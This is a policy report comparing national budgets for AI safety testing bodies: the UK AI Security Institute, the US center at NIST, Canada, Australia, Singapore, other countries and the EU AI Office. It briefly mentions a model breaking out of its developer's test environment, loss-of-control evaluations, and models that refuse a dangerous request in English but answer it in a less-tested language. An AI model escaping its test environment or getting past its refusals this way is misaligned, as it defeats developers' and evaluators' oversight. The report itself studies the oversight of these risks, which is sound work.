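With the two-year spread, the budget would double and then drop back to £60 million. That would suit computing contracts and one-off research projects, but it would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, because the budget that covers their salaries would halve in 2029/30. The government could avoid the drop at its next spending review. *Budget 2026* mentions the review but gives the institute no assurance.

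In either case, the new money more than reverses the 2026/27 cut. It also pays for more than the "current operations" in the 2025 plan, because the Treasury wants the institute to develop technical standards as well as test models.

### Allocation and outturn

All of these figures are allocations. The institute's actual spending is much harder to establish, because the department's main budget lines are too broad to show what a body of this size spends. DSIT's estimate puts AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband, the communications regulator and the data protection regulator. For 2025/26 this line had £108 million for day-to-day spending and £238 million for investment. If the line included the institute's whole £66 million, the institute made up about a fifth of it, and an underspend of a few million pounds could easily go unnoticed among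 the other programs.

DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25, or roughly 5 percent of its budget, according to the National Audit Office (2025), which audits government spending for Parliament. If the institute underspent by the same proportion in 2025/26, it spent about £63 million. But the department's total depends heavily on large bills whose timing can shift. In 2025/26, for example, DSIT moved £180 million for EU programs into later years. The institute's costs are probably steadier, so £66 million remains the best available figure for that year.

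### What the money buys

DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report for 2025/26 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. The institute had also published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers what the models can do in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology.

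Divided among 100 technical staff, the £66 million comes to at most £660,000 (about $884,000) each. This is more than their average pay, because the budget also has to cover computing, other employees and grants to outside researchers. DSIT's research plans do not break the budget down. Dividing one year's budget by the number of models tested would not give the cost of a test, because that number is a running total since 2023.

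The institute pays lower salaries than private companies do, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, though they think it has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. Employing people who accept less money to do public work saves taxpayers money, but AI companies can easily hire them away, and a flat budget leaves the institute little room to make a counteroffer.

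Some of the resources the institute uses may not appear in its budget. The government funds national supercomputers separately, including Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Any free computing time on such machines would come on top of the £66 million, as would the value of the access that companies give the institute to unreleased models. The institute could not buy that access on the open market.

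The institute's best-known product is probably Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Part of the budget therefore pays for work that other governments benefit from without sharing the cost.

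Only some of the AI Security Institute's work concerns catastrophe. When Kyle explained the new name to a parliamentary committee in February 2025, he listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which it published in *Science*. Britain's spending on studying the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration must therefore be smaller than the institute's full budget, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

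### What it does not buy

The institute depends on the companies' goodwill to see their models. A larger budget would not give it a legal right to see them, and Parliament would have to pass a law to create one.

In 2025, ministers twice turned down the idea of giving the institute statutory powers. When an MP asked in July whether the government planned to do so, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, meaning where a hospital, bank or other organization applies them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in the House of Lords when asked about "binding regulatory functions" for the institute (also on Parallel Parliament).

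That approach works reasonably well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine where it is used. It is much less suited to dangers that arise before a product is sold, such as a model breaking out of its developer's test environment, because there is not yet a point of use for any regulator to oversee.

The weakness became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked the frontier companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. A delay of that length can be enough for the institute to miss the chance to test a model before its release.

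### Is the institute still fit for its task?

The September dispute led to a wider argument. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in a magazine for parliamentarians on 23 October, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed increasingly powerful agents, but that its position was delicate. The Treasury announced the £120 million the next morning.

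The main argument for the existing model is its results. An advisory body with no powers has tested more than 30 models, hired scarce specialists and produced tools that other countries chose to adopt. Companies may also share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector who could fine them. The government responded to the growing risk by adding to this model rather than replacing it. On 12 October the Cabinet Office promised a set of protective measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release issued jointly with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

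Critics in Parliament accept most of this praise but still think the arrangement is inadequate. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of statutory powers for access. Britain has also not defined which harms are acceptable, does not require companies to report incidents, and has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". So even if the institute had perfect access and found a serious danger, the company could still release the model.

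The same committee, under its earlier name, had also complained about the institute's slowness to reply. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) told Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting requested almost two months earlier, in July. The delay may just have been poor scheduling during a move between ministries. But MPs will probably want quicker replies from the institute, since its budget may soon rise by half or more.

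Legal powers would not solve everything. The committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company could respond by releasing it there late or not at all. Such a law would also not have settled September's dispute, in which American companies were responding to a request from their own government. The argument for a statutory right is stronger when the obstacle is a company's reluctance, because the company would then have to weigh refusing against losing British customers.

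Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different solution, making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. It could develop Inspect into a common standard and help set the requirements that firms must meet to evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. They also want it to work with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency on techniques for verifying what AI developers do and for tracing the actions of AI agents. They admit that supporting the assurance industry goes beyond the institute's current remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

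Their plan would make the institute more useful when companies or the US government shut it out. But certifying firms and setting standards cannot replace seeing the most dangerous models early, which few other public bodies in the world can do. The plan would also compete for the same hundred or so specialists.

Both sets of reforms would cost money that the 2025 plan did not include. If Parliament gave the institute power to demand models and halt releases, even £90 million a year might look small, because the institute would have to investigate companies, justify its decisions and defend them in court against some of the richest firms in the world.

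## What does the United States spend on its AI testing center?

Congress let the US center spend up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. President Trump has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet passed that year's spending bill. A temporary law funds the center at about the 2026 level until 11 December 2026. NIST, the agency that houses the center, has a much larger AI budget, and some press reports have confused the two budgets.

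### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and "AI" in the autumn of 2026.

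The center's early budgets are hard to trace because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* combines them in one line with the rest of the agency's AI work, which includes research on measuring AI systems, guidelines, benchmarks and standards. For fiscal 2025, the submission gives only the total for that line. Congress funded that year with a year-long stopgap law, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

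| Fiscal year | All AI work at NIST | The US center | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0m | included in the NIST figure | appropriated |
| 2026 | $56.0m | up to $10m | appropriated |
| 2027 | $73.0m | $27m | requested |
| 2027, until 11 December | about the 2026 rate | about the 2026 rate | temporary law |
| 2027 to 2032 | – | $20m a year | authorization proposed in a House bill |

NIST committed $38.2 million of the $51.0 million Congress provided for AI in 2025, leaving about a quarter unused. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, so it was evidently relying on money left over from earlier years. NIST doesn't say how much of the unused money was the center's.

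Slow hiring probably explains part of the shortfall. NIST had 81 AI positions in 2025 but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. For 2026 it planned 93 positions and the equivalent of 82 full-time staff, while the agency's research account as a whole was shrinking from 2,675 positions to 2,450. Even so, all of NIST's AI work would employ fewer people than the UK institute has technical staff.

### The $55 million and the $10 million

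The fiscal 2026 figures come from an explanatory statement, a document in which the House and Senate tell agencies how to divide the money in a spending bill. The statement told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the center less without breaking the instruction.

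The $55 million includes the center's $10 million. NIST's table shows $56.0 million for AI in 2026, and the total would have been at least $65 million if the two amounts were separate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, interprets the figures the same way in a letter to Congress (ARI, 2026). Press reports that give the center the whole $55 million are therefore wrong and overstate its funding by a factor of more than five. The center's $10 million is an eighth of the UK institute's yearly budget, whereas $55 million would be about two-thirds.

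At least half of the center's $10 million must have come from money that NIST already had for AI, because NIST's AI budget line rose by only $5 million between 2025 and 2026.

The other $45 million or so also has some relevance to safety. NIST says its AI work is meant to make measurements of "performance, reliability, and security" more consistent, and better measurements would help anyone who tests a frontier model. But most of this work would be useful even if AI posed no danger of catastrophe, because companies also need to know whether their ordinary products work. The $10 million is the better figure for comparison with other countries' institutes, although it leaves out some useful research.

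The money also came late. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later. Trump signed it on 23 January (James, 2026, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*). Almost a third of the fiscal year had passed by then, including the longest government shutdown on record.

### What the president requested for 2027

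In its submission, NIST asks for $73.0 million for AI in fiscal 2027. For the center, it asks for $16 million on top of an existing base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. The slides that Gates and Szakal presented in June list an increase of $17 million and a total of $28 million.

The two totals probably differ because of an inflation adjustment. NIST starts with the $56.0 million that Congress provided for AI in 2026, adds $0.947 million for inflation, and requests a further $16.053 million. If the center had $10 million in 2026 and received the whole adjustment, its base would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and the requested increase would bring it to exactly $27 million. The $17 million in the slides is the difference between $73 million and $56 million, so it already includes the adjustment. Adding it to an $11 million base gives $28 million, which counts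 nearly $1 million twice. This is a reconstruction, but it fits all the published figures, so $27 million is the safer total to use.

About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The remaining $5 million is for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. Its aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values" has little to do with catastrophic risk.

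The request would add 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST assumes that a quarter of the posts will be vacant during the first year, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. The scientists and engineers would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, depending on their grade. Frontier AI companies pay their researchers far more, so more posts may be vacant than NIST assumes.

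Pay and benefits for the new staff come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. The largest other items are research contracts ($3.0 million), services from outside the government ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million). NIST does not list computing power separately.

The submission also has a target for what the center should produce, measured in published reports on rapid tests and evaluations of frontier models.

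| Fiscal year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 |

With the increase, the center's 2027 budget would be about two and a half times as large, but the center would produce only twice as many reports. Dividing the budget by the number of reports gives about $3.4 million per report with the increase and $2.8 million without it. The budget also covers standards work and tests that the center never publishes, so these figures are not the actual cost of a report. The targets are still modest, since eight reports a year would not cover every important model from American and Chinese developers. NIST expects no growth after 2029, and by then there may be many more systems to test.

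### An increase inside a shrinking agency

The center's $16 million is the only program increase in NIST's request. The agency's total would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million. Excluding the one-off projects that members of Congress added in 2026, the cut would be 28 percent.

Under the request, NIST would lose about a third of its budget for quantum science and slightly more than a third for biotechnology. The request would also end federal funding for a $175 million program that advises small manufacturers and cut $53 million from basic research on measurement. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million. That cut is small, but it is awkward for the center, which has to test AI systems for cyber threats and could use help from NIST's other security experts.

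The budget request would give the center the agency's only increase. It would also cut the country's main science agencies by 31 percent overall, as James reports, so the increase suggests that the administration favors the center. But the administration requested a much larger increase elsewhere in the same department, an extra $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That is 13 times the increase for the center and would nearly double the bureau's budget.

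### The House and Senate bills

The published totals do not show whether either chamber would give the center its $27 million, but they roughly indicate how easily either could do so.

The spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May has $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding community projects, which members of Congress choose. That is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the committee's Democrats, and about $4 million less than the president requested. With that amount, the House could fund the center's full increase only by accepting nearly all of the president's cuts to NIST's other research. The House total for NIST is much larger than the president's only because it keeps the manufacturing program and adds $275 million for community projects.

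The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The bill summary in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists artificial intelligence, quantum science and weather research among the fields the bill supports, but gives no amount for AI. The bill text, the committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), carried a notice that it was still a draft for the committee to revise.

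Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* shows that the Senate bills keep most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels. Congress also rejected most of the cuts Trump wanted for 2026, including a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary. Keeping budgets level protects NIST's laboratories, but it would deny an increase to the center, the only part of NIST for which the president wants more money. If the Senate repeated the 2026 figures, the center would get about $10 million again.

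The two chambers will probably settle the center's share in the explanatory statement for the final bill, as they did for 2026. Until then, the center depends on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate but not start new programs. The current resolution covers ten weeks and expires on 11 December. At $10 million a year, the center can spend about $2 million in that time.

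Congress could pass the 2027 bills by then or extend the stopgap. A full-year extension, as in fiscal 2025, would probably leave the center with about $10 million until the end of September 2027. Even a shorter delay would make it harder to hire the 34 people the center wants. It cannot safely offer permanent jobs with money that Congress may never provide, and each month of waiting leaves less of the year to recruit.

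### The bill that would authorize $20 million a year

Many people outside government want the center to have more money. In its April 2026 letter, ARI asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the center. The other signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. Like the administration, they mainly cited innovation and American leadership, though they also wanted to protect the public from harm. They did not suggest an amount. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

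Two months later the House Science Committee considered its bill to write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Without such a law, a later commerce secretary could close the center or rename it again. The bill's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. That would total $120 million over six years if Congress appropriated the full amount every year.

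The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. The amount in the bill is twice what the center received in 2026 but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for all the work the center would have to do and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment because he thought it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the center needed, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill reached the full House. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher amount but did not want the question of money to endanger the bill.

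Obernolte's uncertainty was reasonable, because the center's costs depend on how many models it tests, how thoroughly it tests them and how much computing time developers provide for free, and none of these was settled in June 2026. His $100 million appears to have been a rough estimate of what a much larger center would need, and he gave no breakdown of it at the markup. The figure was ten times the center's appropriation and somewhat more than Britain planned to spend on its institute.

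The committee was more willing to expand the center's duties. The markup record from House Science Committee Republicans lists three amendments that members adopted by voice vote. One ensures that the center develops standards for AI agents. Another adds research on explainability and interpretability, which means understanding why a model produces its outputs. A third directs the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems help build better ones. This is close to the danger that the UK institute's directors described to the prime minister in November.

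All three tasks need scarce specialists, and the bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the limit but withdrew that one too, because the right number was also unclear. The committee therefore sent the House a bill with more duties than the original but the same money and the same limit on expert staff. Members can still change this on the House floor.

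Obernolte was also working on a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would give the center a legal basis, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. Combining these measures could bring the center to a vote sooner, but it would also tie a proposal the committee supported unanimously to a much more divisive one.

### The center in November 2026

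Besides its money problems, the center had no permanent head by November, had lost staff and no longer published its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November. A new director had arrived in April and lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since been acting director while also running NIST, which has more than 2,500 staff.

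The center used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped. The reason is still unclear. It could be an order from higher officials, a staff shortage or concern about revealing dangerous information, and each would call for a different response.

Whatever the cause, the halt makes the center's budget much harder to judge. NIST measures the center's success by the number of reports it publishes, so private tests don't count. Private tests can still be useful, because a developer can fix the weaknesses they reveal. Publishing the details of a cyber or biological threat could also help an attacker. But without published results, Congress and outside researchers can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether a company acted on them.

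The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets national safety standards. The center cannot require AI companies to do anything, so publishing was one of the few ways it could pressure them.

Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that officials at the center were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The evidence for this arrangement is therefore weaker than the evidence for the halt in publication, and the center is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

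Critics worry that the White House could politicize decisions on serious matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that it might change or play down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out such policy. The worry is stronger because the White House Accord leaves much of the checking to the companies, and the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they keep their promises. If the center found that a signatory had failed to control a dangerous model, it would embarrass both the company and the president who had praised its cooperation.

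Others think closeness to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center is a small office in a standards agency, with an acting director and a budget of $10 million, and it has little influence in Washington. White House support could help it recruit a permanent head, get earlier access to models and win arguments with larger agencies. Trump is also now paying attention to AI. He has set up what he calls a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

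The hope for more money has less support so far. Trump requested the increase to $27 million in the spring, months before anyone reported the new arrangement, and Congress had not provided the money by early December. The fiscal 2028 request will be a better test, because the administration is preparing it after the AI incidents of 2026 and now that the center is closer to the president. A larger request would still need votes from some of the lawmakers who have been asking why the reports stopped, and they may be reluctant to pay more for a center whose results they cannot see.

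## What do the other countries and the European Union spend on their institutes?

Canada and Australia each plan to spend the equivalent of $5 million to $8 million a year on an AI safety institute, less than a tenth of the UK institute's planned budget. The S$10 million a year often quoted for Singapore comes from a research program that is older than its institute. Japan, South Korea, France, India and China rely on existing organizations' staff and laboratories, so their AI safety spending is hard to separate from other budgets. The EU AI Office is larger than most of the institutes, but much of its work is enforcing a law.

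The table uses rounded exchange rates of $0.72 for a Canadian dollar, $0.70 for an Australian dollar and $0.78 for a Singapore dollar. National income is approximate gross domestic product in 2025.

| Country | Period | Yearly budget | In US dollars | National income | Dollars per million of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2026/27, before the October addition | £60m | $80m | $4.0tn | $20 |
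| United States | fiscal 2026 | up to $10m | $10m | $31tn | $0.32 |
| Canada | average over five years, original budget | C$10m | $7.2m | $2.3tn | $3.1 |
| Australia | 2026/27 | A$10.5m | $7.4m | $1.8tn | $4.1 |
| Australia | each year from 2029/30 | A$7.9m | $5.5m | $1.8tn | $3.1 |
| Singapore | average over five years from 2021, all digital trust research | S$10m | $7.8m | $0.6tn | $13 |

As a share of GDP, Canada and Australia spend roughly ten times as much on their institutes as the United States does, but a fifth or less of what Britain does.

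But national income measures what a country can afford, and the work costs about the same everywhere because testing a frontier model takes as much computing time and as many specialists in Canberra as in Washington. The UK institute's budget is at most $884,000 per technical staff member. At that rate, Canada's yearly average would support eight technical staff and Australia's long-term budget six. Both countries could employ more people by spending less on computing and grants, but neither could run a testing program as large as the UK's.

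### Canada's C$50 million

Canada launched its institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50 million (about $36 million) over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That was about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion package for developing and adopting AI in that year's federal budget. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne had first shown interest in such a center a year earlier at Bletchley.

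The Canadian institute's initials are CAISI, which the US center also used until the autumn of 2026, so a search for "CAISI funding" can easily return a figure for the wrong country.

A small office in the federal innovation department sets the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Two existing organizations manage most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awards grants to Canadian and foreign scientists for projects they propose. The National Research Council, the government's own research body, carries out projects that ministers or partner institutes want, for example on cybersecurity. The C$50 million therefore pays for research spread over many laboratories, and Canada has no single counterpart to the UK institute's team of testers.

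Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister of AI, reports that by late 2025 CIFAR had announced ten grants for risky but promising ideas, and two longer projects with larger teams. The National Research Council had begun 13 projects. The briefing does not give the number of staff.

Only part of this research concerns the kind of catastrophe described at Bletchley, though all of it is reasonable for a government to pursue. One of CIFAR's two longer projects deals with AI-generated content in the justice system, and the other with AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The ten grants cover subjects ranging from misinformation to getting models to act in line with human values. The National Research Council's projects include deepfake detection and safe robots as well as the risks of autonomous AI agents.

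The clearest exception is a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute, signed in July 2025, for research on aligning AI with human intent. This research bears directly on the Bletchley Declaration's concern about control, but its funding is only a tenth of the average annual budget.

The topics are mixed partly because the original mandate was so open. The Logic reported that when Canada launched the institute, officials had not decided which risks it would test for or whether it would try to examine models before release. The institute has since signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. Most frontier models come from foreign companies, over which Canada has less influence.

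The C$50 million figure may now be out of date. In June 2026, Canada committed more than C$200 million to four bodies under its new AI strategy (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). They are the safety institute and the three national AI research institutes, Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which mostly do general AI research. Nothing suggests that the government divided the money equally, which would give the safety institute another C$50 million, as much as its whole original budget. The table therefore keeps the C$10 million average, which is probably too low for 2026.

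### Australia's A$29.9 million

Australia has the clearest figures of any country outside Britain and the United States. *Appendix A* of its December 2025 mid-year budget update lists the institute separately, with an amount for each year.

| Year (July to June) | Budget | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | A$3.6m | $2.5m |
| 2026/27 | A$10.5m | $7.4m |
| 2027/28 | A$7.8m | $5.5m |
| 2028/29 | A$8.0m | $5.6m |
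| Each year from 2029/30 | A$7.9m | $5.5m |

The first four years total A$29.9 million (about $21 million), though the text beside the table gives A$29.8 million, presumably because of rounding. The budget peaks in 2026/27, when the institute has to recruit and equip a team, then falls by a quarter and stays nearly flat in cash terms.

Australia's funding, in the last row, is unusual because the government has promised it every year with no end date, whereas Canada's original budget covers five years and Britain's plan stops in 2029/30. The open-ended commitment should help with hiring, though A$7.9 million is a small sum.

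Press reports have made both of the usual mistakes with these numbers. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* gives the institute's funding as just under A$30 million "a year for the next four years", but that is the four-year total. The A$225 million in the headline is for getting AI used in the public service, and is also a four-year total, more than seven times the institute's. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* gives the right totals but puts Australia's four-year sum next to A$120 million for a single year of the UK institute. A hurried reader would conclude that Britain spends four times as much, when on yearly averages it spends 16 times as much.

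Australia's government announced the institute in November 2025, a year and a half after promising one. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, said Australia had committed to it in Seoul in May 2024, according to an interview transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which runs the institute. The institute replaced a planned advisory body meant to develop mandatory rules for AI. It advises agencies and regulators but has no regulatory powers.

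In early 2026 the institute was still recruiting. Its first general manager for AI governance, Kate Conroy, had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. At a committee hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the government had not announced her appointment and why the institute's budget was so much smaller than those in Britain and Canada. Pocock was mainly worried about democracy, society and jobs, and did not base his case on catastrophic risk.

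Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and expected the institute to become stronger over time. He also compared it to the British and Canadian institutes because all three were part of government departments. This is a weak answer to a question about money, since a department can house an institute with six specialists or one with a hundred. His point about timing is better, because a new institute can't sensibly spend A$100 million in its first year, and the Australian budget nearly triples in the second.

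Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, proposed in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, April 2026) that the institute receive up to A$100 million (about $70 million) a year. She called the increase "modest" and compared it with the federal budget of A$735 billion. A$100 million is about 0.014 percent of that budget, but nearly 13 times the institute's own long-term budget. At that level, Australia would spend about $39 per million dollars of national income, almost twice the British rate before the October addition.

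Chaney argued largely on economic grounds, saying that AI safety is a growing industry and that Australia could lead it. NIST and American advocacy groups made a similar case for the US center. Such arguments may persuade a finance ministry, but they would also justify funding the safety work that sells best, such as checking business software, ahead of research into rare disasters.

### Singapore's S$10 million

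Singapore's figure dates from July 2021, nearly three years before the country had an AI safety institute. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which develops and regulates the digital sector, promised S$50 million (about $39 million) over five years for "digital trust capabilities", according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). The quoted budget apparently comes from dividing that sum by five, which gives S$10 million a year.

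The money went to a new Digital Trust Centre, whose subjects included privacy, identity, fairness and compliance as well as safety (iTnews Asia, *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*). On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute (Nanyang Technological University, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Nanyang Technological University hosts the institute (IMDA, *About Trust Technologies*).

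The S$10 million overstates spending on AI safety if most of it still pays for work on privacy and identity. It could also be too low, because it may leave out IMDA's own staff, and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes the center and IMDA as partners in testing AI. The original five years also ended in mid-2026 if they began with the announcement. Singapore's $13 per million of national income is therefore too uncertain to show that the country spends more on AI safety, relative to its size, than Canada or Australia.

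Singapore relabeled an existing center, so its institute had researchers, a host and an administration on the first day. Australia needed well over a year to get from promising an institute to its first recruits. But relabeling also means that a country can join the list of governments with a safety institute without increasing its spending.

### Institutes that borrow their staff

Several other governments built their institutes mostly from organizations they already had. When these organizations lend staff to an institute, they usually keep paying the salaries, so the cost stays in their accounts. Suppose six agencies each lend two engineers, and each engineer costs $150,000 a year. Taxpayers would pay $1.8 million a year, but the institute's own budget could be zero. A country that paid the same twelve engineers through a separate budget line would look more committed while spending the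 same amount.

- **Japan** opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for software and cybersecurity. Several ministries and agencies take part. Its early work included guides to evaluating AI systems and attacking their safeguards, which companies can use on ordinary products as well as frontier models.
- **South Korea** opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis.
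- **France** announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's defense and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it. The national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team of digital experts do the technical work.
- **India** announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that would work with universities and other partners. It belongs to the "safe and trusted" part of the national AI program, which had only about ₹205 million (a little over $2 million) over five years in the original plan. Early projects covered bias, privacy and deepfakes more than severe harm.
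- **China** presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. It links universities, laboratories and policy institutes, and represents them abroad. Members already did safety research of their own, and the word "development" in its name covers much besides safety.

India's sum averages less than half a million dollars a year, about 11 cents per million dollars of national income. It is not in the table because it comes from an early plan for a group of research projects, and because partner universities probably bear some of the cost. For the other four, a yearly figure would mean little unless we also knew how many people the host and its partners lend.

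This arrangement suits a field with very few specialists. A cybersecurity agency already has people who know how to break into systems, and they can test AI models without leaving their jobs. But the agency can recall them for more urgent work, such as responding to an attack on a hospital. Lawmakers also struggle to check whether the government is doing more about AI risk than last year, because the spending isn't in a single budget.

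### Why the EU AI Office is hard to compare

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office within its digital policy department in early 2024. The office does a quite different job from the UK institute, although its staff of more than 125 by 2025 makes it look like the closest match.

The AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. The law lets it demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers, the office needs more lawyers, investigators and people who can write guidelines for companies than a testing institute without enforcement powers, which needs few. The office also supports European AI research and startups, so its total budget includes spending on AI capabilities and adoption.

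Dividing the office by function would only partly help. Counting only its AI safety unit would exclude the lawyers whose demands can give testers access to a model, but including every official who handles a legal complaint would make the EU's testing effort look much larger than it is.

The law also requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks at their own expense. A small public budget can therefore lead to more testing in the EU than in a country without such a law.

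A 2025 Commission tender is the closest thing the EU has to a testing budget. It offered about €9 million (roughly $10 million) over several years for outside help in evaluating dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. All of that money is for work on severe harm, which is true of few other institutes' budgets. But the total is about as much as the US center may spend in one year, and it leaves out the salaries of the office's own technical staff. The table therefore has no row for the EU.

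### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the EU, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute, and Kenya had no institute. India and China were not founding members.

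In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done that year. It also drops "institutes", which makes it more accurate, since some members are ministries or regulators. Britain took over as coordinator.

The members share the work. Canada and Australia lead research on AI-generated content, which mostly concerns fraud and disinformation, and published a plan for it in July 2025. Singapore and Britain lead tests of models in many languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. These tests are relevant to catastrophic risk because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less.

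The network also stayed active when political support weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, members published results from joint model tests and a list of tools for assessing risk. That July they met in Vancouver, alongside a machine learning conference, to decide on priorities and governance.

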